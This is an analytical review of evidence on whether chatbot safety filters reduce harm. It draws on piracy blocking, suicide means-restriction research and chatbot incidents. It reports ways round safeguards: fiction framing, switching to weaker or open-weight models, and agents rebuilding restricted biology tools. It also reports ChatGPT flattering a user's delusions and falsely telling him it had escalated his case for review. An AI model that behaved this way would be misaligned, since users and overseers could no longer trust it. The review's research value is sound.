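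*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered website blocking in the United Kingdom. It compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them less, and tracked their visits to other pirate sites and to legal services.

| Date | Sites blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay only | No increase in legal viewing, more visits to other pirate sites |
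| 2013 | 19 | Less piracy, more use of legal subscription services |
| 2014 | 53 | Less piracy, 7% to 12% more use of legal subscription services |

The important finding here is that the first block, of The Pirate Bay alone, had no measurable benefit for legal services, even though the site was among the best-known pirate sites in the world. The film industry's trade association helped fund the research centre behind this work, but it is unlikely to have wanted that result.

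In a simple model, the first few services to block a request have very little effect, and most of the benefit comes from the last few. Suppose ten services offer equivalent help and each person knows three of them, chosen at random. If two services block a request, everyone still knows one that doesn't. If five block it, 8% of people know only services that do. That share rises to 47% if eight block it and 70% if nine do.

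People who couldn't pirate a film could watch it legally for a few pounds, and many did. Someone who wants an AI's help with an attack has no legal alternative, so a block might need to be more complete to have the same effect.

### Rival chatbots, search engines and open-weight models

Moving to another chatbot is easier than moving a forum. A forum is worth visiting only if other people visit it, so members drift away when a move thins out the conversation. A chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it, so the Reddit and Kiwi Farms studies probably understate how many people would switch between AI systems. They may overstate switching when only one system can give the help people want, because very few organisations can train a leading AI model, while volunteers can put a forum back online in days.

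How much a blocked person gains by switching depends on the weakest safeguards on any model good enough for the task. Audits find that chatbots differ widely in what they will answer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. A strong safeguard makes rewording slower and less likely to work, which lowers s if people then give up but leaves it unchanged if they switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

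Search engines can replace AI for some kinds of help but not others. In mid-2025, a blocked user who went back to a search engine would have lost little on laboratory work like that in the Active Site trial, but a lot on written tests like those of Zhang and colleagues. Both trials compared AI with the internet, so this loss is already counted in d, not s.

Open-weight models are the hardest source to safeguard. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the AI Security Institute explains that people who download a model can often remove its safety classifiers, and can often undo protections added late in training with few resources. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse. In the institute's tests on protein models, this filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but the effect did not necessarily last through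 further training.

How much these models add to s depends on how far they trail the best filtered ones. That lag limits how long a filter can restrict access to a new capability. In the invented example from the start, a filter averts 3.8 incidents a year if s is zero. If an open-weight model catches up after six months and s jumps to 0.9, the filter averts 1.9 incidents in the first half of the year and 0.19 in the second. The developer's next model may pull ahead again, so filtering can still be worthwhile even if each lead is short.

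An open-weight model can match the leading models on one task and be useless on another, so no single number of months describes the lag. A test that the AI Security Institute published in October 2026 includes examples of both.

### Rebuilding restricted tools

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. Many are freely available, but some developers restrict access, partly to prevent misuse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists replicating such tools as one way AI agents could undermine those restrictions. Restricting access to a tool does much less to prevent misuse if an agent can rebuild it from a published paper.

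Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested this for the institute and SecureBio. They gave coding agents the training data for a tool, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had no internet access. The researchers then scored each rebuilt tool on one measure of performance, as a percentage of the original's score. They used three tools:

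- a closed-source tool that designs molecules, the simplest of the three
- ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape
- RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures and is the most complex

The average scores over three attempts with the full paper were as follows.

| Agent | Closed-source tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
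| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

On ProteinMPNN, Kimi K3 did about as well as OpenAI's model and not far short of Anthropic's. No agent rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high by returning structures scientists already knew, and Claude's best attempts produced a very narrow range of shapes. The failure to rebuild RFdiffusion3 may be due more to the time limit than to the agents, since its own published training code also scored 0% after 12 hours.

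Each attempt cost only about $13 for the closed-source tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. By contrast, dozens of academics worked on retraining the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 from scratch.

The result is weaker evidence about restricted tools than it first appears. Only one of the three tools was restricted, and the test for that one was whether the molecules it proposed were chemically valid, a much lower bar than whether they would do anything useful. ProteinMPNN is open-source, and the researchers found signs that some agents remembered it from their training. The agents also received the data, which an outsider might struggle to collect. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that controlling access to data deserves more attention, because withholding the code alone does not guarantee control. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*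 (2026), the AI Security Institute says it expects agents to get better at rebuilding these tools.

The test included a small example of substitution. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded model, but it refused the task. They carried on with four others, two of which anyone can download. For this task, they lost only whatever Fable 5 might have done better than those four.

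### When friction is enough

A block makes help harder to get even when equivalent help exists elsewhere, because the person has to think of another source, find it and try again. During weeks of outages and changing addresses, Kiwi Farms lost most of its casual users but only half of its committed ones. People who act on impulse or don't care very much are the most likely to stop. A block may also give them time to reconsider. In a Twitter experiment that Cima and colleagues describe, showing people a message when they were about to post something toxic reduced the number of toxic tweets, although a small minority rewrote theirs to be worse.

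Friction will do much less to stop someone who has weeks to plan and needs only one answer, because trying a second chatbot adds little work. Friction could still matter if the plan needs help at many stages and only a few models are good enough to provide it.

These differences mean that an average substitution rate can be misleading. Suppose a filter blocks 140 low-effort people, of whom 30% find the help elsewhere, and 50 committed people, of whom 95% do. The help would raise the chance of success by half a percentage point for a low-effort person and by six points for a committed one. The filter then averts 0.49 incidents among the low-effort people and 0.15 among the committed, or 0.64 in total. A developer who used the average substitution rate (0.47) and the average increase in success (1.9 points) would estimate almost 2, about three times the correct figure, because the people whom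 the help would benefit most are also the most likely to find it elsewhere.

The balance may be more favourable for ordinary violence and self-harm, since many people act during a short crisis and need no technical help. Delaying them by a few minutes could then prevent more harm than withholding any amount of information, as long as they don't switch to another method.

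## What suicide prevention research says about restricting means and information

Public-health researchers have spent half a century studying whether obstacles prevent suicides or only move them elsewhere. Because they count deaths, their work comes closer than platform research to showing what a filter might achieve for people in crisis. Most of it concerns means restriction, policies that make a method of suicide harder to reach or less lethal. Content filters withhold information instead, and there is less evidence on the effects of doing that.

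### Why an obstacle can save a life

Suicidal crises are often short. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said they had first thought of that attempt ten minutes or less before making it. This figure relies on survivors' memories of a crisis and may not apply to people who died, some of whom had planned for weeks.

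If a lethal method is out of reach during those minutes, the crisis may pass, or the person may use something less lethal and survive. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation and adds that fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves later die by suicide. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from ending their lives at an American bridge. Decades later, about 94% were alive or had died of natural causes. However, another person had stopped them, which is a greater intervention than a barrier alone.

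Because suicide methods differ in lethality, restricting one can reduce deaths even when many people switch to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt suicide by a method that kills 40% of them. After a restriction, 40 make no attempt and 60 switch to a method that kills 10%, so deaths fall from 40 to 6. If all 100 had switched, 10 would have died. In the formula for incidents averted, a blocked person who finds equivalent help counts as a complete failure, but a switch to a less lethal method is only a partial failure. A chatbot's filter would have this benefit only if people ended up with something less dangerous than they had asked about, and they might instead end up with something more dangerous.

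### Barriers at known sites

Authorities put up barriers or nets at some bridges, cliffs and railway stations known for suicides. Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, pooled nine studies. Deaths at the sites fell by 86%, deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, and total deaths by the same method in the study cities fell by 28%. For years this was the best evidence that only a minority of deaths shift to other sites.

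Pirkis and others have since revised the finding. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies that also counted deaths elsewhere. The pooled rate ratios for barriers and similar restrictions used alone are below, where 1 means no change.

| Where deaths were counted | Rate ratio, after compared with before | 95% confidence interval |
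|---|---|---|
| The site itself | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| More distant sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| Sites of another or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| All deaths by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

The 44% rise came mostly from one study in Toronto. According to *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*, deaths at nearby bridges rose by 63% in the first years after the barrier went up, probably because of news coverage, but fell by 20% over the longer term.

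The raw counts give a rough idea of how much displacement the newer analysis could have missed. Before the restrictions, there were about 4.9 deaths a year at the average site and about 21 by the same method in the wider area. Preventing four of those 21, with none moving elsewhere, would cut deaths by that method in the area by 19%. The pooled fall was 23%, which is consistent with no displacement, but the interval runs from 8% to 35%, and a fall of 8% would mean that more than half of those four deaths had moved elsewhere. The lack of a detectable change in total suicides is less informative, because the method accounts for only about 5% of suicides in some of the places studied.

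Evidence from individual bridges is mixed. After a bridge in the Australian state of Victoria got a barrier, Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, found 65% fewer suicides by jumping across the state than earlier trends predicted. The method's share of all suicides fell only from 4.6% to 3.6%, so much of the 65% depends on the projected trend. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) includes the case of a New Zealand city that removed a bridge barrier and later replaced it. Suicides at the bridge rose after the removal and stopped after the replacement, but the city's total by jumping did not change. People seem to have used other sites instead, though the numbers were small.

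### Household gas and pesticides

Until the 1960s, the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers then removed it for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for about 2,290 suicides in 1963, or 40% of the total, and for almost none by 1975. Total suicides fell by 2,021, which is nearly nine-tenths of the number of gas suicides in 1963.

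Some people still seem to have switched methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly so in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, later concluded that a rise in one other method had partly offset the gains among women and younger men.

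In the Netherlands, however, suicides overall rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973, even though gas suicides fell from 14 per million people to 0.4. Clarke and Mayhew argue in *Crime as Opportunity* that this rise coincided with the change in the gas supply but was not caused by it. The figures largely support them. Deaths by other methods rose by about 34 per million, two and a half times the fall in gas deaths. People switching from gas could therefore explain less than half of that increase, and the figures don't establish whether they explain any of it.

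The Dutch figures come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisonous substances in 26 countries. The review compared the change in deaths from the restricted substance with the change in other suicides after 29 interventions. If every prevented death had been replaced by a suicide using another method, the slope relating the two would be −1. It was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). Lim and colleagues conclude that the changes in other methods were coincidental, but the test does not support a conclusion that strong. Their line predicts the fall in deaths from the restricted substance from the change in other suicides, which varied more between countries for many reasons, and that extra variation flattens the slope. The result is evidence against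 complete substitution, but the test could easily have missed partial substitution.

Among means restrictions, pesticide bans have probably saved the most lives. Sri Lanka phased out three highly hazardous pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, compared later deaths with the trend from 2001 to 2010. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389), 394 more suicides by other methods, and 495 fewer suicides in total. If the bans caused all of the extra deaths, other methods replaced about 42% of the prevented pesticide suicides, and the bans still saved about 500 lives that year. The figure of 394 comes from the article's table. The text gives 645, but the table's figure is more consistent with the total, which Knipe and colleagues estimated separately.

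| Policy | Deaths from the restricted method | All suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Household gas, England and Wales, 1963 to 1975 | Almost eliminated | Down 35% |
| Household gas, Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | Down 97% | Up 31% |
| Car emission rules, England and Wales, 1992 to 1998 | Down 58% | Down 8% |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka, 2015 compared with trend | Down 51% | Down 14% |
| Pesticide bans, Kerala (India), by 2015 | Down 48% | Up 3% |

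The car emission rules are the clearest British case of suicides shifting from one method to another. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* reports that total suicides fell in the population as a whole but not among young men or young women, who increasingly used another method. In Kerala, a regional ban cut pesticide suicides by nearly half without lowering total suicides.

Nearly all of this evidence is observational, and much of it comes from the same few places. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of 20 systematic reviews as critically low in quality, often because they had no plan registered in advance or did not list the studies they excluded. Even so, the falls in deaths from the restricted method are too large and too frequent to dismiss, and substitution of other methods usually looks partial.

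One company's filter on one chatbot covers less of the supply than the most successful policies did. Changing the gas supply affected every kitchen in a country within about ten years, whereas emission rules applied only to new cars and worked less consistently. Lim and colleagues also found that pesticide bans did better than licences. The filter is more like a licence, which left the product on the market for some buyers.

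Restrictions can matter even when they are easy to get around. In 1998 the UK limited how many tablets of a common painkiller a shop could sell in one pack. Anyone could go to another shop, much as a blocked user can open another chatbot. Steeg and colleagues cite a review in which five of six studies found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31%. Early findings on deaths were mixed, but in the data Lim and colleagues used, deaths from the drug were 40% lower five years after the limit than in the year before it.

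### Reporting and imitation

Much of what a chatbot could give a suicidal person is information, rather than means such as tablets or gas. The largest body of evidence on information concerns news. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 20 studies. In the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

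For general reporting, the rate ratio was 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) for each additional article. At the central estimate, fifty more articles would mean about 10% more suicides, but the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. So the data don't show whether general reporting does harm.

The celebrity result also has weaknesses. The most loved celebrities get the most coverage, so grief may explain some of the effect that the analysis attributes to reporting, and there are signs that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. The 30% rise in suicides by the reported method is better evidence that details matter, because grief alone would not obviously push people towards one method. That figure doesn't measure extra deaths, though, since some of those people might have died by other means.

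Researchers call imitation of suicides in the news the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel whose hero kills himself. It affects people who weren't looking for the information. Someone who asks a chatbot about a method has already thought of it, so refusing to answer may prevent less harm than studies of news coverage suggest. Those studies apply more directly to information a chatbot gives without being asked. A model that brings up a method in reply to someone who has only said they feel hopeless does roughly what reporting guidelines ask journalists not to do.

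The best-known test of such guidelines was in Vienna, where suicides on the underground had been rising since 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and persuaded newspapers to cut back their coverage. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts on the network fell from 19 in the first half of the year to 3 in the second. The numbers stayed low for five years. Some fall was likely anyway, because campaigns tend to start when a problem is at its worst, and one of the studies found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports. But a chance peak would not readily explain why the numbers stayed low for so long.

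Studies of attempts to repeat this success have mostly measured news articles rather than deaths. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies of whether guidelines changed reporting and only three of whether they changed suicides. After guidelines came out, articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method, but there was no clear fall in suicides. The pooled rate ratio for suicides was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. Austria had the largest fall, most evident in regions where newspapers cooperated closely, while results in Canada were weaker.

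### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

Netflix released the first season of "13 Reasons Why", a drama about a teenager's suicide, on 31 March 2017. In a study of US deaths first published in 2019, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues found that suicides among people aged 10 to 17 were 29% higher in April 2017 than earlier patterns predicted. A separate 2019 analysis, led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, estimated a 13% rise over three months among people aged 10 to 19.

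Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. Study of Suicide Following Release of 13 Reasons Why*, used the same data but adjusted for the rising national trend and for the tendency of each month's rate to resemble the last. The increase among boys in April was no greater than in March, before the series was released. Romer concluded that monthly national totals are too coarse to show whether the series increased suicides.

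That objection is hard to answer, because none of these data show who watched the series and youth suicide was already rising. The series may well have caused deaths, but a single release date with no comparison group is poor evidence either way. A developer who judged a new filter by national suicide figures would have the same problem.

### Stories of people who came through a crisis

Some news coverage of suicide may protect people. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until others remind him of another way. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared about 500 Austrian newspaper items with the suicides that followed, and found fewer suicides after stories about people who had coped with a crisis. Newspapers don't choose their stories at random, so the study found only a correlation, but experiments have since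 tested the idea.

*Effects of Media Stories of Hope and Recovery on Suicidal Ideation and Help-Seeking Attitudes and Intentions* (2022) combined randomised trials in which people read or watched either a story of hope and recovery or something unrelated. Among participants with some existing vulnerability, the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. The reduction is small and researchers measured it soon afterwards, but the evidence comes from randomised trials, which are very rare in this field.

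In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a caller to the national crisis line who decides to live, and named it after the line's phone number. A 2021 analysis in the *BMJ* found that during the 34 days when the song attracted the most attention, the line received about 9,900 more calls than expected, an increase of 7%, and there were about 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%. The estimate for suicides is very uncertain, and it seems large for so few extra calls unless the song also helped people who never called.

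These studies suggest that what a chatbot says in place of a blocked answer could matter as much as the block. A chatbot can easily describe how other people got through a suicidal crisis. But people in the trials read such stories because researchers asked them to, and someone who had asked a chatbot for something else might not read on.

### Limits on self-harm content and crisis-line notices

Instagram provides the best-documented example of people evading limits on this kind of content. It stopped returning results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had moved to misspelled versions of the restricted tags, which they made more elaborate over time. Posts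 with the misspelled tags drew 15% to 30% more engagement, and their tags expressed more toxic and self-harming content.

The study shows that a list of banned words catches a smaller share of the content it targets as users adapt. A classifier based on meaning should handle misspellings much better than a list of tags, though people can also reword a request as fiction or research. The study does not show that the restrictions made the community worse. The people who learned new spellings were probably the most committed to begin with, and less committed users who stopped looking would not appear in the data. The study also did not measure anyone's health.

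Search engines usually leave the results in place and add a notice with a crisis line's number. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. People who saw a notice were neither more nor less likely to search for suicide-related information again. People whose results included more prevention pages were more likely to search for prevention later. The notices seem harmless and any benefit to search behaviour is small, but the study would have missed anyone who closed the browser and rang the number.

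### What happens after a referral

A referral helps only if the person uses it. The referrals on Pornhub described earlier led to very few visits, but most of those users were not in distress, so a suicidal person might respond differently.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app that used a classifier to identify posts by users in crisis and offered them crisis services. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the referral. One of the most common reasons for not using it was that people just wanted to chat with someone. Half of the participants also went through a short automated exchange about what was putting them off. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in that group. Fewer than half of the participants answered, and the trial did not measure suicide attempts. Still, it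 is good evidence that many people don't use crisis services when given only a phone number, and that a short exchange about their reasons can increase use.

Signs and telephones at known suicide sites are the closest physical equivalent to a crisis-line notice. A 2015 meta-analysis linked them to fewer deaths even without a barrier, according to the National Elf Service's summary, *Suicide prevention at suicide hotspots*. Too and colleagues found only one study that tested such measures alone and also counted deaths elsewhere, so there is little evidence on whether people died at other places instead.

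Detecting a crisis is not enough to prevent a death either. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2024) examined a South Korean bridge where a video system alerted staff to people at risk. Staff intervened 2.4 times as often, but the number of deaths did not change significantly (rate ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 2.56). There were only 35 deaths in the study, so it could have missed a substantial benefit. The number of conversations an AI developer's classifier flags is equivalent to the number of interventions on the bridge, and does not measure whether harm fell.

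### When a refusal could do harm

A person in crisis may tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else. A filter that replaces the reply with a refusal may end the only conversation they are having. They might take the refusal as another rejection, decide that asking for help is pointless, or turn to a forum that encourages suicide. The Koko finding supports this concern, since a person who wants to talk gets very little from being told to talk elsewhere.

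Research on human interviewers offers little support for the usual reason for blocking the whole subject of suicide, which is that discussing it might plant the idea. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does Asking About Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking led to a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. But a trained interviewer asking careful questions is very different from a chatbot that might agree with a user's despair over hundreds of messages. If a chatbot does that, ending the conversation early could be safer.

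So the case for a filter is strongest when it withholds details of methods and lets the rest of the conversation continue. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis ask for such details and 9,000 others only want to talk about how they feel (again, the numbers are invented). If withholding the details lowers the share of the first group who attempt suicide from 2% to 1.8%, it prevents two attempts. But if the filter also gives the second group a bare refusal, and that raises their risk from 0.5% to 0.53%, it causes 2.7 attempts and does more harm than good. No one would notice an increase of three in ten thousand in ordinary use.

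Suicidal crises are often short, only some people switch methods when one is blocked, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. These findings describe how people behave, so they should hold for chatbot users too. It is less certain that blocking a chatbot's answer creates enough delay to matter. A physical barrier can send someone across a city, but opening another chatbot takes seconds, which is a short delay even in a crisis that lasts only ten minutes. Someone who already has the means at hand may not need any information. None of the studies above randomly assigned people in crisis to a bare refusal, a referral or a continued conversation and then counted suicide attempts. A developer would need that comparison to choose between the three responses.

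## What cases, incident records and published figures show about deployed chatbots

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that have safeguards, and some of them are suicidal or planning violence. Data on what happened to those people would be better evidence than studies of bridges or gas supplies. But most of what the public knows comes from a handful of cases that ended badly and from figures that companies chose to release.

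Safeguards in such a case can fail at detection, response or follow-up. Detection means noticing that a conversation is dangerous, and it is the only one of the three that recall measures. The response is what the chatbot does next, such as refusing, ending the chat or giving a crisis line's number. Follow-up is what people do afterwards, such as reviewing the account or calling the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

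On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before taking her own life, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what had happened:

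1. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.
3. OpenAI banned the account. It did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.
4. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for spotting banned users who come back had missed it.

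By the measures developers usually publish, the first account was a success, because a classifier caught someone who was breaking the rules, a person confirmed it, and a ban followed. The failure was in follow-up. Detection failed on the second account, which is a clear example of a banned user returning to the service. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened it or how she used it, so the letter does not show whether the ban deprived her of any help.

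A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act, but what they could have done depends on the law and on what the conversations contained, which OpenAI has not published. O'Leary writes that OpenAI brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria, and that it would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The criteria seem to have changed before the attack, but she mentions no review of accounts banned under the old ones. With such a review, OpenAI might have referred this account to the police in time, without any improvement in the classifier.

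The chatbot's responses may have failed too. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a magazine article alleging that ChatGPT told the attacker how to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. The article does not describe its sources, so the allegation is hard to weigh without the transcripts, which may come out in court. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police.

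### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The most important change to the referral criteria is that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider calling the police. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

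OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now handles a case. Classifiers and other tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The value of flagging conversations for human review depends on how many of them reviewers can read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it must review. Suppose classifiers flag 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers can read 1,000. A classifier with higher recall would only lengthen the queue, unless it was also better at putting the most dangerous conversations first.

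OpenAI announced further restrictions in a post on 30 October 2026 and planned to introduce them over the following weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises them. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the same detail is available elsewhere online. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) also reports this measure.

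Withholding facts about past attacks that anyone can look up can't prevent much harm by keeping people ignorant, because the substitution rate must be close to 1. Any benefit would have to come from something else, perhaps from not feeding an obsession over hundreds of messages. Ending chats and pausing accounts can also make warning signs harder to detect, because OpenAI sees only conversations on its own service and its reviewers can't follow a person who moves to another chatbot. A teenager's parents might still notice warning signs. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

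### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Unlike the Tumbler Ridge case, which began with a user's rule-breaking messages, the case of Allan Brooks was dangerous because of what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs over about 300 hours and more than a million words.

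Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran them through open-source classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

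Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversations, and OpenAI has not said whether it was using them on live conversations in May 2025. His results therefore don't show that OpenAI ignored weeks of warnings. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but that description assumes the classifiers were running at the time. If they were not, the failure was in detection.

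The percentages also don't show that these classifiers would have singled Brooks out, because chatbots of that period agreed with many people. If the same classifiers flag half of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary chats, 85% is unusual, but one flagged message means very little, and a working alarm would have to look for long runs of them. To judge whether such an alarm was practical, OpenAI would need to know how many ordinary conversations would also trigger it.

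The failure to follow up is much better documented. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the matter and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no way to request a review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the "severe psychological impact" on him, and they replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back twice with more detail and received further generic replies.

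OpenAI did not need a classifier to detect the harm at that point, because the user had identified it himself, described it accurately and sent his description to the company. His report still does not seem to have reached anyone who could act on it. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

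Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The formula for incidents averted always counts a move to another chatbot against a filter, on the assumption that the person is looking for something harmful. But for someone whom a chatbot is misleading, a second opinion may be the best help available.

### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had been using as a therapist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist had not known how serious her condition was.

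ChatGPT detected the risk at least once and gave the standard response, recommending the US crisis line to her. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line, and there is no public record of anyone following up. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Wilcox's view is consistent with the low interest in referrals in the Koko trial.

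Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but it is also possible that Rottenberg would have told nobody without the chatbot, in which case a filter that shut down the subject would have taken away the only place where she talked about it. The transcripts can't settle this because they don't show what she would have told someone else if she hadn't had ChatGPT. Her parents chose not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, to refuse requests for harmful information, and to direct people to crisis services and someone they trust.

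Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. The family alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and that he made several suicide attempts while he was using it. Their lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit quotes selected portions of the chats that need more context, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It also said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

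Those two accounts could both be true. A chatbot can agree with a user's despair in one message and give a phone number in the next. If the figure of 100 is right, detection worked repeatedly, and the weak points were the rest of each response and the lack of any follow-up. Another referral is unlikely to change much when a person has apparently not used dozens of earlier ones. However, a developer's statistics might count every referral as a desired answer.

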